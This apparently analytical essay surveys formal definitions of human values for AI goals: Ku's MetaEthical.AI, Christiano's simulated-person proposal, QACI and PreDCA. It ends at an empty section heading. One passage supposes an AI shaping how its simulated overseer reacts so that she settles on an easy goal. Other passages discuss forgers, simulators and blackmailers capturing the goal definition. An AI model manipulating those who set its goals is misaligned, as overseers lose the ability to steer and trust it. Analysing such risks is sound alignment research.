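In a discussion under the 2021 post *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku said the matching combines ideas from the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett. Chalmers proposed that a physical system runs a given computation when its physical states can be mapped to computational states so that the causal transitions between physical states mirror the steps of the computation. Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on the beliefs and desires it ought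 to have.

Suppose a brain has only two states, quiet and firing. Every second it receives a signal from the skin, either cold or warm. While it fires, it presses a button. Its full causal description has four rows, one for each combination of state and signal.

| State now | Signal | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| quiet | cold | firing |
| quiet | warm | quiet |
| firing | cold | firing |
| firing | warm | quiet |

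In one candidate decision algorithm for it, the agent believes whatever the latest signal indicates and prefers the warm signal. It also believes that pressing the button changes the signal and that the signal otherwise stays the same. So it presses the button when it is cold and not when it is warm. An implementation function translates "firing" into "believes it is cold and presses", and "quiet" into "believes it is warm and does not press".

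There are now two routes from a brain state to a decision. When the quiet brain receives a cold signal, the first route is to let the brain run, which makes it fire, and then translate the result into a belief that it is cold and a decision to press. The second is to translate first, which gives an agent that believes it is warm, and then let the algorithm respond to the cold signal, so that the agent changes its belief and presses. Both routes give the same result, here and in the other three rows. Mathematicians say that such a mapping commutes, and Ku requires it to. If we had translated "firing" into the warm belief and "quiet" into the cold one, the mapping would have failed on the first row.

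Commuting alone is easy to achieve. We could translate both brain states into a single state called "idle" and write an algorithm that always stays idle. The two routes would agree every time, but the algorithm would explain nothing about the brain. Ku therefore asks that the algorithm be ambitious, meaning that it should explain as much of the brain as possible.

Two further requirements make up what Ku calls charity. The first is that the algorithm should be probabilistically coherent, which excludes an agent that is 80 percent sure it is cold and 80 percent sure it is warm, and its beliefs should fit its own picture of what causes what. The second is that it should be instrumentally rational. If we kept our candidate's beliefs but said that it prefers the cold signal, it would fail this requirement, because it would press the button exactly when it has the cold signal, expecting the press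 to end that signal.

The last requirement is that the algorithm compress the brain's transitions into a short description. Compression doesn't help with a table of four rows, which is already shorter than my sentences about wanting warmth. But 300 neurons that are each either on or off have about 10^90 possible states, and a table would need a row for every combination of state and signal. Any description that fits on a computer has to use some pattern in the transitions, and beliefs and preferences are the kind of pattern Ku's program looks for. The program is uncomputable because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description.

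The little brain also has a second reading that passes every test. In this reading, the agent prefers the *cold* signal and believes that pressing keeps the signal as it is, while not pressing changes it. So it presses when the signal is cold and holds still when it is warm. This agent is as coherent and rational as the first, behaves the same way, and takes about as many words to describe. The choice between two such readings could depend on which one happens to take fewer bits to write in the programming language.

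The program would have more evidence if the brain could learn. If a learning brain received a long run of seconds in which every press changed the signal, and it then kept pressing in the cold, the second reading would have to attribute to it a belief that its own evidence contradicts. The coherence requirement would count against that reading. Ku says that the program considers a brain's responses to all possible inputs, which is far more than anyone could observe. If we had only a recording of the two-state brain on one cold afternoon, "always presses" would fit it perfectly.

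The requirements can conflict, so the program also needs a rule for trading them off. For example, a man might say he wants to lose weight but eat cake every night. The shortest account of him may be that he wants cake. A more charitable account is that he wants to be thin but has less willpower in the evenings. Which algorithm "best satisfies" the requirements depends on how much compression to give up for a given gain in charity, and Ku had to choose that rate.

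### From present values to rational values

So far the program has identified what a person values now, but Ku, like Yudkowsky, wants the AI to follow an improved version of those values. The outline defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its decision algorithm would reach if it made more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value.

The decisions in question are higher-order decisions, about what to value or how to decide, rather than ordinary decisions about what to do. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. The person's decision algorithm includes a higher-order utility function that scores such decisions, and by "more optimal" Ku means scoring higher on this function, so the standard is the person's own. Ku calls the theory officially neutral about what people's higher-order standards are, but suspects that they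 come to some version of reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and judgements have been adjusted until they support each other.

Ku first tried to extract these standards from the brain and apply them directly. The brain proved too messy for this, so the 2019 version instead simulates all the ways the person might continue from the present. Each continuation ends with a utility function. The program combines these functions, giving more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's higher-order standards (optimality), keep the person recognizably the same agent (agential identity), and are more likely to happen.

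Suppose Mara wants the town to turn a vacant plot into a car park. She also thinks she should not hold opinions about the town that she has never thought through. Suppose too that she has three possible continuations, and the program multiplies the three scores.

| Continuation | Optimality | Identity | Likelihood | Weight | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it through | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 | garden |
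| Carries on as before | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.140 | car park |
| Falls under a developer's spell | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.006 | car park |

The garden wins narrowly, by 0.162 to 0.146, although Mara wants a car park today and will probably go on wanting one. If her chance of thinking it through were 0.15 and her chance of carrying on were 0.75, the first two weights would be about 0.12 and 0.15, and the program would output that Mara rationally values a car park. With other numbers, or with a rule that counted likelihood for less, her better reasoning would win easily. The result can therefore also depend on how the definition combines the three weights.

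For this step, Ku uses a social welfare function, the same kind of rule that later combines different people's values. Ku calls it a "parliamentary procedure" in which a person's possible future selves act as delegates, some with more votes than others.

### The dispute over distortion

The program scores identity because a person can change a great deal in simulation. Ku wanted to uncover someone's own dispositions, not those of a stranger or "a funhouse mirror distortion". But reflecting well also changes a person, so the program needs to distinguish those changes from ones that turn the person into someone else.

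A reader of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* asked how anyone could tell whether a value had been distorted, and by how much. Ku replied that a distortion is a change in value caused by anything other than satisfying one's higher-order standards, such as noise, bias or mere association. The reader objected, "One person's bias may be another person's taste." The reader also argued that if distortions are departures from a perfect norm shared by everyone, then they contain much of what makes a person unique, so a program that removed them would remove the person.

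Ku answered that noise and bias were examples of what the definition would probably catch, not part of the definition itself. Ku also does not believe in norms that all agents share. Because humans share an evolutionary history, Ku expects their standards to overlap a great deal, with subtle differences from development and environment. Even two people with the same standard could end up with different values if the standard takes their present state into account.

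Ku also denied that "distortion" was meant to cover every kind of irrationality. The program has to put a person in some circumstances to simulate her, and the concept corrects for the influence of those circumstances. A higher-order standard that is outweighed during reflection is not a distortion. Ku compared it to a prima facie reason, which counts until a stronger reason overrides it.

I think this supplies the missing criterion and answers more of the worry about uniqueness than Ku claimed. Suppose a simulated Mara comes to love liquorice because a kind nurse used to give it to her. That is a distortion unless her own standards allow her to pick up tastes in this way, and most people's standards surely do. Her present love of jazz is not a change, however she came by it, so the definition doesn't apply to it. Some of the worry remains, because Ku said in 2021 that our conscious desires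 and first-order views don't matter that much unless the standards we appeal to in reflection endorse them. A love of jazz might therefore count for little if a person's standards don't address it.

The reply does rely heavily on `implemented_by`. Whether a change in Mara's values is a taste or a bias now depends on which of her dispositions are higher-order standards and which are habits, and the program can distinguish these only by using the decision algorithm it has matched to her brain.

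A reader raised a harder case in the comments on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*. The reader thought that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play, and that many people are in games that make them want to keep those views fixed rather than reflect on them further, and asked how the algorithm would handle them. Ku replied that this was not a problem, because the theory avoids such distortions and follows the paths on which people reason correctly from their fundamental norms.

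This conclusion seems premature, because a wish to freeze one's values is a wish about one's values and so looks like a higher-order standard. Ku said in 2019 that such a standard is not a distortion, even when it is overruled. Only another higher-order standard can overrule it, and most people probably have one, such as a wish not to be wrong. If someone has none, or only a weak one, the program would presumably leave the frozen views unchanged, and the status game would still have shaped the result.

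### From a brain's own terms to things in the world

Mara's rational utility function is still expressed in her own terms. Suppose she wants to keep the tree her grandfather planted, and her neighbour wants to fell the oak that shades his kitchen, which is the same tree. The program cannot detect their disagreement until it identifies what each of them is thinking about, so before comparing people, it replaces their mental expressions with what those expressions refer to in `w`. Ku calls the result an extensional utility function.

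The account of reference starts from sense data. A sensory state refers, as a primitive, to its own occurrence, and all other reference is built from this using logic and causal structure. According to Ku, a system can come to refer to outside things by reasoning about causes as Pearl's axioms prescribe. We may then explain its behaviour better by giving its thoughts the content "the cause of this and that sensory state" than by giving them the content "this sensory state", and because that cause is in the outside world, the thoughts refer to something outside the system.

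One reader objected that desires can't be identified by looking only inside a head. A simple thermostat opens or closes a switch, and we can't tell what it is for until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. To find out whether two thermostats have conflicting goals, we would have to trace their wires. Similarly, a superintelligence might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states if the first human it found had a wire in the pleasure centre, but that they value healthy babies if it found humans in their ancestral environment.

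Ku answered that the simplest systems with goals refer only to their own sensory states. My two-state brain is little more than a thermostat, and on this view its goal (on the first reading) is to receive the warm signal, not to have a warm room. To determine whether two such brains have conflicting goals, the program would use the world model to check whether a warm signal for one tends to mean a cold signal for the other. The wires affect whether the goals conflict, but they don't change either brain's goal.

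This relies on the distinction between what an expression refers to and its intension, which is roughly a function that gives, for each way the world might be, what the expression would refer to there. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may well pick out the same animals, yet they differ in meaning, because in another possible world some animal has one organ and not the other. The intension does not depend on what the outside world is actually like, so Ku can take intensions from the brain and use `w` to determine the referents.

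The reader accepted most of this but asked, "better explanation for whom?" A being that knew the position of every particle could predict Mara's next move from physics alone, without mentioning her wishes. The reader would want to tell such a being, "model me according to my own standards for intentionality". The definition in Ku's program requires compression, however powerful the being that applies it, so this being would still have to find the algorithm that scores best. None of the five requirements addresses whether a person would recognize herself in that algorithm.

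### Combining people, and the gambles that had no ranking

The last step uses a social welfare function to combine the extensional utility functions of everyone in `bs`. Ku suggests thinking of this as choosing a centre of gravity between them.

In the 2019 version, these utility functions were ordinal, meaning they ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another. A reader of the outline noticed that such a ranking doesn't determine how the program would choose between the middle of three outcomes and an even chance of the best or the worst.

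The combined ranking alone can't determine what the AI should do when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that it puts a garden first, a playground second and a car park last. The numbers 10, 9 and 0 express this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. With either set, an even chance of garden or car park has an average value of 5. The AI should therefore build the playground if it is worth 9, but take the gamble if the playground is worth 1.

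This is a serious gap for an AI that has to act, because its actions rarely have certain results. Unlimited computing power would not have helped, because the first version was undefined at this point, not merely uncomputable.

Ku agreed that the ordinal functions would probably have to rank lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). This is the standard solution. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a ranking of lotteries that meets a few consistency conditions fixes numerical utilities, up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Suppose a garden is worth 10 and a car park 0. If somebody is indifferent between getting a playground for sure and a 90 percent chance of the garden with a 10 percent chance of the car park, the playground is worth 9. But the change adds work to the earlier stages, because the program now has to find people's attitudes to risk in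 their brains, and the compromise between them has to meet the consistency conditions too.

Another comment on the outline concerned the list of outcomes. If everyone agrees that two outcomes are the same and the program therefore stores them as one, the distances between people's rankings change, and the compromise may change too. For example, suppose seven residents vote, and an option gets one point for every option that a resident ranks below it. Five residents rank the garden first, the playground second and the car park third. Two rank the playground first, the car park second and the garden third. The garden gets 10 points and the playground 9.

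Suppose the world model now distinguishes a car park with white lines from one with yellow lines. No resident cares about the colour, so each ranks the two equally, in the car park's old position in their ranking. The garden then gets 15 points and the playground 16, so adding the distinction makes the playground win.

Other voting rules avoid this trap, but ranking lotteries does not by itself remove it. Ku replied that the initial version assumed the ontology was given, perhaps by an oracle or by the world model the AI had inferred.

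### The state of the code

Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known language whose basic objects are those of set theory. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku half apologizes for this, since philosophers would have preferred English and mathematicians formulas. But Ku had much more experience with programming than with writing mathematics, and could use a compiler to check for bugs and a console to try things out. Ku regards the program as a notational variant of a philosophical theory in mathematical logic.

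Early on, parts that had looked easy to define kept turning out to need more philosophy. Over time the gaps became merely technical, and eventually Ku could find none. Automated tests, which run a procedure on a sample input and compare the result with the expected output, then uncovered more bugs, mostly minor ones that Ku thought a sympathetic programmer could have fixed. By late 2019 about 42 percent of the procedures had a test. "Admittedly, these are generally the easier functions and simpler test cases", Ku wrote, since code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on real computers. Ku thought that using stand-ins for the computationally demanding parts would help considerably, and expected the bugs in the untested code to be fairly minor too.

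It is unclear how much the figure should reassure us, because the procedures that matter most philosophically, such as the search for the best decision algorithm, are presumably among the hardest to test. Such tests also tend to miss problems like the one with gambles. They can confirm that a procedure ranks outcomes, but a reader had to ask whether a ranking was enough.

Ku invited readers to name a function that nobody knows how to compute. The only uncomputable step Ku knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, which could be replaced with a finite approximation. The other steps should be computable, though their complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". An approximation that stops early may miss the shortest description, so the program might attribute a different decision algorithm to the same brain.

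Ku has often thought of MetaEthical.AI as a scaffold. Someone who rejects one component, such as the account of reference, might replace it with a rival theory and keep the rest. Ku even allowed that every component might eventually be replaced, and hoped that this would be more like the replacement of Newton's mechanics, which engineers still use, than like the abandonment of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

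## Three other formal definitions of what people value

Ku's program needs exact theories of belief, desire and good reasoning to determine what anyone values. Christiano's definition, written seven years earlier, needs almost no such theory because it leaves the philosophy to a simulated person and adopts whatever she eventually decides. Two later proposals, QACI and PreDCA, try to pick out the right people from a mathematical description of the whole universe, a task that Ku and Christiano had both left to whoever supplies the brain data.

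### A person and an unlimited computer

Christiano published his definition on his blog in April 2012. It combines a mathematical model of one human brain, H, with an ideal computer, T, that has unlimited time and memory. T is easy to write down, since either the textbook definition of a Turing machine or an exact specification of Python with unlimited memory would do. The simulated person types programs into T, reads the results and thinks for as long as she likes. The process eventually returns a number, the utility U, which the AI aims to make as high as possible.

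*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to calculate. But an AI cannot change the number of primes, so how could it raise U?

Suppose the simulated person uses T to simulate many possible universes, finds those that contain the AI, and watches what it does there. She returns 0.9 if the people in them fare well and 0.1 if they fare badly. The AI's program is then part of the calculation that defines U, and it must make the same choice there as it makes on its real computer, so U is 0.9 if the program helps people. This affects an agent's choice only if the agent can reason about the calculation and uses a suitable decision theory. Christiano had in mind updateless decision theory, in which an agent considers what would follow from each possible output of its program, wherever that program runs.

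Returning a number gives the simulated person fine control over the AI. For example, she could reserve the highest numbers for cases where the AI replaces itself with a quite different kind of agent she designed.

The definition finds H by searching for a model that explains recordings of a real brain. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described how such a search can go wrong. If the universe is deterministic and its laws have a short description, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may simulate the entire universe and then point to the person. Roughly 820 bits are enough to point to a cell one Planck length across at one moment, because the observable universe has room for about 10^185 such cells and is about 10^61 Planck times old. Directly describing the trillions of connections in a brain takes vastly more bits. The shortest program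 would then fit the recordings perfectly, but it would contain no separate model of the person to connect to T.

A worse possibility raised in the same post is that the person is living in a simulation run by an agent with far more computing power. This agent could control what she says by altering her surroundings without her noticing. Changing the measure of complexity may solve some of these problems individually, but Christiano found no general solution.

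### What the simulated person might do

One reader of the 2012 post imagined being in her place, kidnapped and put in a box for life to answer a single moral question, and thought the prisoner might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that with unlimited computing power, she would start by making herself an extremely pleasant place to work. She could then create colleagues, perhaps copies of herself or people reconstructed by simulating worlds like Earth. Another reader doubted the last option because searching through simulated worlds would create terrible ones along the way, and no moral person would run such a search.

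A pleasant place to work also carries risks. She might begin by creating an attractive companion and never get round to the question. Small early decisions about her surroundings could shape all the later ones, and designing her own world might change her as much as an untested drug would. Christiano granted that her values could change. For example, he argued that anyone with an infinitely powerful computer will soon realize that she is in a hypothetical situation, and he suspected that in her place he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

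Changes in values during reflection are harmless if everyone who reflects long enough ends up with the same values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers this hope, and likens the right utility function to a beacon on the highest hill, which any traveller on a lower hill will eventually notice. Its author thinks this possible but would not bet the future of sentient life on it. If people do not converge, the result may depend on whose brain the designers choose, at what age they copy it, how long they let it think, and even whether the model gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity to suffer from it may be part of what makes them sympathize with others.

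Since T runs whatever the person types, one program with an endless loop could keep the process from ever returning a number, and U would then be undefined. Christiano's first precaution was a time limit, which would let her safely run anything that takes less than, say, a million years. But he also wanted her to eventually run arbitrarily long computations, and no fixed limit allows that. A reader suggested keeping the limit and giving T one more instruction, which reports in a single step whether a given program halts. She could then learn whether a potentially endless search would succeed without running it. This would put U further beyond what programs can calculate, but U would still be well defined. Under either precaution, U would be undefined if the person herself never finished.

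Another objection is that the simulated person might be selfish. If a large part of what people value, even after reflection, is their own welfare, she might return high numbers only when the AI devotes itself to simulations like her and neglects the people outside, because when she thinks "I", she means the simulated person. The reader who raised this objection noted that it affects indirect normativity in general, including Yudkowsky's version, because one being reflects and another is supposed to benefit. A selfish copy could ignore a note asking her to favour the original. The designers could choose an unusually unselfish person, but then the AI would not be following the values most people have.

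The AI might also influence the person who is supposed to guide it. She simulates it, so it could choose its behaviour based on how she would react, and perhaps get her to settle on a goal that is easy to satisfy. One reader answered that the AI has no influence over a program that never looks at it, so the simulated people should take no input from the AI and should treat running it inside their world like running any other dangerous AI. This is sensible at first, but in Christiano's design they eventually have to look at the AI, because that is how they steer it. He pointed out that they would then have an advantage, since they could watch the AI reasoning about them before deciding on the number.

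The arrangement resembles a trade, because the AI controls our world, which the simulated people care about, and they control the number, which is all the AI cares about. Agents that can trade at a distance may also be able to threaten each other. In the online discussion *an argument against indirect normativity*, one participant granted that a distant agent could use blackmail to take over an AI whose designers had not prepared for it, and that nobody yet knew how to describe an AI that is immune. But this weakness comes from how an AI makes decisions, so it would exist whether or not the AI's goal was indirect.

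### Trusting a person or trusting a theory

In the comments on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Wei Dai, the computer engineer who proposed updateless decision theory, asked Ku to compare MetaEthical.AI with Christiano's definition. Dai liked that Christiano's design is more agnostic about metaethics, and he was not convinced by Ku's stronger assumptions. Ku's theory of what makes a value rational is part of the code, whereas Christiano's simulated person can find out if moral claims work quite differently from what the designers expected, and answer accordingly.

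Ku answered that simulating an entire person also simulates her biases. The simulated people might become wiser, but they might equally be "stagnating in their moral blindspots", going subtly insane in their strange new circumstances, or gradually becoming people who no longer share the originals' values. Ku compared clever safeguards against this to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to rescue a bad theory of the planets. Ku thought it would be cleaner to understand exactly what good normative reasoning is and extrapolate only that. Ku was not satisfied with trusting any human's morality, since even the most virtuous people in history had moral flaws that are glaring in hindsight.

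The dangers are real, but Ku's and Christiano's definitions differ less than this answer suggests. The 2019 version of Ku's program also simulates the whole person's possible continuations, so biases affect it too. Ku's code determines which continuations get the most weight, whereas in Christiano's definition the person decides for herself what to trust. Later humans recognized the flaws of virtuous people, which is some evidence that human reflection corrects itself given enough time.

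Ku accepted that a program with a built-in theory of ethics may be brittle, and suggested checking whether people's concept of "ought" matches the theory in the code. Ideally, the program would contain a theory that corrects itself, so that any adequate starting point eventually leads to the right theory. But with that addition, MetaEthical.AI would also depend on a long process of reflection going well.

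### QACI: changing a file and reading the answer

In 2023, Leake and Persson, of Orthogonal, published the mathematics of QACI, or "question-answer counterfactual interval". Suppose a researcher's computer holds one file on Monday, and a week later she has stored a second file on it. QACI is defined in terms of what the second file would have contained if the first had contained a different question. The researcher answers from an ordinary office, without an infinite computer that might unsettle her, and in a week she has little time to become a very different person.

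The difficulty is to say all this without the words "researcher", "office" or "Monday". Leake and Persson begin with a universal quantum Turing machine, on which some starting tape, α, produces our physics, whatever it is. They give each tape a weight proportional to 1/(n + 1)², where n is the tape read as a binary number, so a pattern L bits long has a weight of about 2^(−2L). They apply the same rule to time, so a state of the world that appears after a million steps keeps a weight of about one in a trillion. Halving the weight at every step would leave it with 2^(−1,000,000).

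The location function, Loc, finds a file in such a universe. For example, a toy world's state could be the string 110110, with the file 01 in the third and fourth places. A program f splits the state into the file and everything else, 11··10, which Leake and Persson call τ. A second program, g, puts a file back into the gap. Given the file 10, g produces 111010, which is the same world with a different file. Together, f and g provide both the file's location and the counterfactual.

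Nobody has to supply f and g, because the definition sums over all possible pairs. Each pair contributes to the total with the weight

simplicity of (f, g) × δ(ω) × average over b′ of [shared past of ω and g(b′, τ) ÷ running time of f and g].

Here ω is the state in which the pair finds the file, δ(ω) is the weight of that state among the times to be searched, and b′ runs over all files of the same length. In the toy world, a pair that reads the second and third places and then flips both bits also finds 01, but it needs a longer program, so it counts for less. Two states share a past to the extent that the same earlier states could lead to both. This penalizes a g that changes the file but also changes much of the rest of the world. The running time penalizes programs that compute the file at length instead of reading it.

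A two-bit file would have accidental matches everywhere. The files in QACI are enormous. Every answer carries a signature that alone has 2^31 bits, or about a quarter of a gigabyte. Leake and Persson thought that if this length was not enough, no manageable length would be.

One evaluation has to locate four pieces of data, and each search can use the same information, ξ. For example, ξ might be a recipe for extracting the contents of a particular laptop's memory from physics. If the recipe takes 10,000 bits, and the date and memory address for each piece of data together take another 100, four separate descriptions would take 40,400 bits. With a shared recipe, they take 10,400.

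Once Loc has found the question file, g can replace it with a new question, q′. The definition then looks for an answer in the future of the changed world. It can't simply look for text, because every short text is there somewhere. If the question is "What is 2 + 2?", the office contains a 4 and a 5, for instance on the keyboard. The answer file must therefore have the form

Sign(π, q′) = Hash(π followed by q′), followed by π,

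where π is the answer and Hash scrambles its input into a string of 2^31 bits that nobody is likely to produce without doing the calculation. A reader of the proposal could see no purpose in such a signature. It has at least two. A 5 on the keyboard has no signature in front of it, and the signature on an answer to one question does not fit another question.

A decoding program could still cheat by reading the 5 and calculating the signature itself. The hash is deliberately slow to compute, and slow programs count for less, so cheating reduces a program's weight. Leake and Persson hoped to find a formal test to establish that neither f and g nor the AI is calculating the hash, but they did not have one.

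The first question is "return a good scoring of actions". The definition interprets the answer as mathematics and evaluates it to get a function, u, that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1. The researcher doesn't have to work out the scoring by herself in a week, because her mathematics can use the QACI function itself to put further questions to counterfactual versions of her and combine their answers. Each of them starts on the same Monday, which limits how far any one person can drift, though mistakes can still build up in the messages they pass along. She may also be in the same position as Christiano's simulated person, because if the original file contained random data, a researcher who opens it and finds a question in English will know that she is in the counterfactual world.

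To score an action, the definition covers every possible universe and every way of locating the question in it. It also requires two very large records of observations, one from before somebody generated the question and one from between then and the AI's launch. In each case it finds the answers, divides their weights by the total, and only then combines the scoring functions. The division has a large effect, for example when only two candidates remain: the real office and a simulation in which a forger has made signed answers easy to find.

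| | Weight of the candidate | Weight of all answers in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real office | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| Forger's simulation | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.00012 |

If the products determined influence, the forger would have four times as much as the researcher. After the division, the weights of the answers in each candidate sum to 1, and the researcher has three times as much influence as the forger.

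A forger with a quarter of the influence still has a great deal, and capture by an outsider is the main danger Leake and Persson discuss. Their first defence is that, for each pair of programs, Loc keeps only the states with the highest weight in δ. These should be the closest in time, so Loc should select the original file over a copy that an attacker makes much later. Otherwise they rely on the two records of observations to identify the right world. They considered tying the definition more closely to the AI by also locating its action or running code, but could not tell whether this would prevent the failures they feared.

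The final step is also unsettled. The definition could average the scoring functions or use a bargaining method that leaves less room for threats between them. Leake and Persson wrote down both options with a symbol they explain as "maybe define this way, but i'm not sure". QACI is therefore still undefined at this step, as Ku's first version was for gambles, though most of the rest is exact.

### PreDCA: finding the people who could have stopped the AI

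In 2022, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy outlined PreDCA, which stands for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". The AI looks for agents that came before it and could have prevented it from existing, decides which of them are the humans it should serve, and adopts their utility functions. QACI, by contrast, identifies its human by a file on her computer.

Kosoy's framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses hypotheses that cover both the physical world and the outputs of all programs. ("Infra" refers to allowing for uncertainty that no single probability distribution can express.) To find out whether a program is running somewhere, we change its output in the hypothesis and see whether the physical world changes too. Suppose a computer is testing whether 2^82,589,933 − 1 is prime, and the screen shows that the number is prime. If the test had the opposite output, the screen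 would look different, so the test is running.

This criterion wrongly includes some programs that nothing runs. Suppose a second program tests whether the same number is composite, and no computer runs it. If its output were different, the number would not be prime, and the screen would again look different. Kosoy has acknowledged that, strictly speaking, the method finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about. That is a problem if, for instance, we care whether a mind is actually suffering and not whether somebody has worked out how it would feel.

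The next step is to determine which programs are agents and what they want. Let G be a program, G* the policy it actually follows, and U a candidate utility function. Then

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)],

where π is a policy drawn at random from some distribution ξ (a different object from the ξ in QACI), and U(π) is the utility that would result if G followed π. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G, then g is 10. Almost any behaviour is perfect by the standard of some absurdly detailed utility function, so Kosoy subtracts the Kolmogorov complexity K(U). A table would otherwise count as brilliant at being exactly the table it is. The probability that G has the utility function U is proportional to

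2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)],

which is 2 to the power g − K(U).

For example, suppose a robot chooses left or right 20 times. Each time, food is on one side, and a light shows which. The robot chooses the side with the food 18 times, and it goes left 10 times. If random policies choose by tossing a coin, and we assume plausible complexities for three utility functions, we get the following result.

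| What the robot might want | K(U) | Random policies that do at least as well | g | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 8 | 211 in 1,048,576 | 12.3 | 4.3 |
| Going left | 5 | 59 percent | 0.8 | −4.2 |
| Exactly these 20 choices | 25 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20.0 | −5.0 |

Food is about 600 times as probable as the wish to make exactly these choices, despite the robot's two mistakes.

Kosoy's formula also separates two readings that Ku's requirements could not. The two-state brain that presses a button when it is cold might want warmth, or it might want cold and be wrong about what the button does. If pressing really does change the signal, no policy produces more warm seconds or fewer cold seconds than the brain's own. Every random policy therefore does at least as well at staying cold, so g is zero for the second reading. The formula can separate the readings because it depends on the agent's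 results and not on its beliefs. For the same reason, it may misjudge people who are systematically mistaken. For example, a doctor who bled his patients to cure them would seem, by his results, to have cared less about cures than he did.

A reader found a problem with longer lives. If random policies choose each action by coin toss, and the person performs more actions than it takes bits to describe her brain, the formula may imply that she wants to act exactly as her brain does. Suppose the robot's complete program is 1,000 bits long and it keeps finding food 90 percent of the time. Each further choice adds about 0.53 to g for food, but 1 for "behave exactly like this program". The second utility function carries a complexity penalty of about 1,000 bits however long the robot runs, so it scores higher than food after about 2,100 choices.

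The result depends on the distribution ξ. If ξ favours policies with short programs, as the Solomonoff prior does, it gives the robot's own policy a probability of at least about 2^(−1000), so g cannot exceed 1,000 by much. Subtracting the utility function's 1,000 bits leaves little or nothing, so food still scores higher. If the shortest policy that does as well as the robot is "follow the light", at 15 bits, food scores about 15 − 8 = 7. The reader's objection shows that the choice of ξ can decide what PreDCA takes someone to want, but it doesn't defeat the measure.

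An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have prevented the AI's code from ever running by following a different policy. This is hard to evaluate under a hypothesis that already implies that the agent builds the AI, because supposing that it doesn't contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests applying the test to vaguer versions of the hypothesis that don't specify whether the agent builds the AI.

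Many people could have prevented any given AI from existing, including the programmers' grandparents, so Kosoy proposes to identify the user as the nearest of these precursors. One agent is near another if, when it acts at random for a while, much of that randomness appears in what the other observes. The user sees nearly every symbol that the AI displays, so almost all of the AI's randomness would reach her, while more distant people would receive less of it or receive it later.

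PreDCA then uses the utility function that the user had *before* the AI existed, so the AI gains nothing by changing her afterwards. This protects her from the drift that worried Christiano's readers, but it also leaves out the reflection that was the purpose of his design. One critic expected the user's utility function to include a wish to leave the big questions to future generations, which an AI serving her would respect. The critic still doubted that any measure could separate people's deep values from the many quirks of their civilization, so those quirks might permanently shape the future.

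Another limit of the framework as it stood was that an agent could give positive but not negative value to the running of a program. The framework therefore could not represent a wish for less suffering, which is a wish for certain programs not to run.

### Attackers who pose as the user

An AI that considers every hypothesis about its world will consider that it might be in a simulation. Whoever runs the simulation could have chosen not to run the AI, so they count as a precursor, and PreDCA might adopt their utility function instead of the user's. Unlike QACI's forger, who creates false answers, this attacker impersonates the user.

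Kosoy's first defence is the classification step, in which the AI discards every hypothesis containing a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. To recognize humans, it could use the measure g, the computing power that an agent seems to have, and a rough model from neuroscience. The critic thought that a rough model would not be enough, because the attackers come from a search through an immense number of hypotheses, some of which will contain agents that the model cannot distinguish from humans. Kosoy also named the feasibility of a good classifier as one of her main concerns, since she had no concrete plan for building one.

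Her second defence would make the classifier unnecessary. She conjectures that two agents will come to hold compatible beliefs if they share a universe, start from compatible priors and can each see what the other sees. Suppose the AI finds it plausible that it is in a simulation. The AI constantly interacts with the user, so a simulation that can fool it indefinitely must include a detailed copy of the user. The user should therefore find the same hypothesis plausible. If the conjecture is true, the AI will settle only on hypotheses that the user would also accept, and in all of them that person is still the user.

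Kosoy saw two weak points in this argument. A simulation might contain only a coarse copy of the user, which the AI could fail to recognize as an agent. The conjecture may also require the two agents to have similar utility functions. If it does, the AI would have to start with the user's values to be guaranteed to end up with them, unless someone finds a way to exploit this circularity.

Discussing the protocol, a commenter suggested that the argument makes an attack harder without ruling it out. A real AI cannot compare all hypotheses, so it has to use shortcuts to search among them. The search might favour hypotheses in which the human is the user but the AI's model of her is slightly wrong, in a way that changes its actions. Kosoy replied that instead of using such shortcuts, the AI would run an algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges on the correct hypothesis with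 high probability. She hoped that a theorem would exclude every undesirable hypothesis, and left its exact assumptions, and how to ensure that they hold, for future work.

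## What a definition in code proves and what its inputs assume

Kosoy left PreDCA's central theorem for future work, but Ku had a whole program to show in 2019, and it is tempting to treat that program as a kind of proof. The abstract of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* describes "a fully technical ethical goal function for AI" and a reduction of philosophical problems to "merely" engineering ones, on the supposition that unlimited computing power and complete models of the world and its brains are available. This suggests an argument in four steps:

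1. The program is in a language with exact rules, so every expression in it has a definite meaning.
2. So the program defines a function from models of the world and of brains to a goal for an AI.
3. So the thing it defines, people's idealized values, is a coherent target.
4. So the remaining work is engineering.

Ku does not lay the argument out like this, and some of the steps are much better than others.

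### From exact rules to a coherent target

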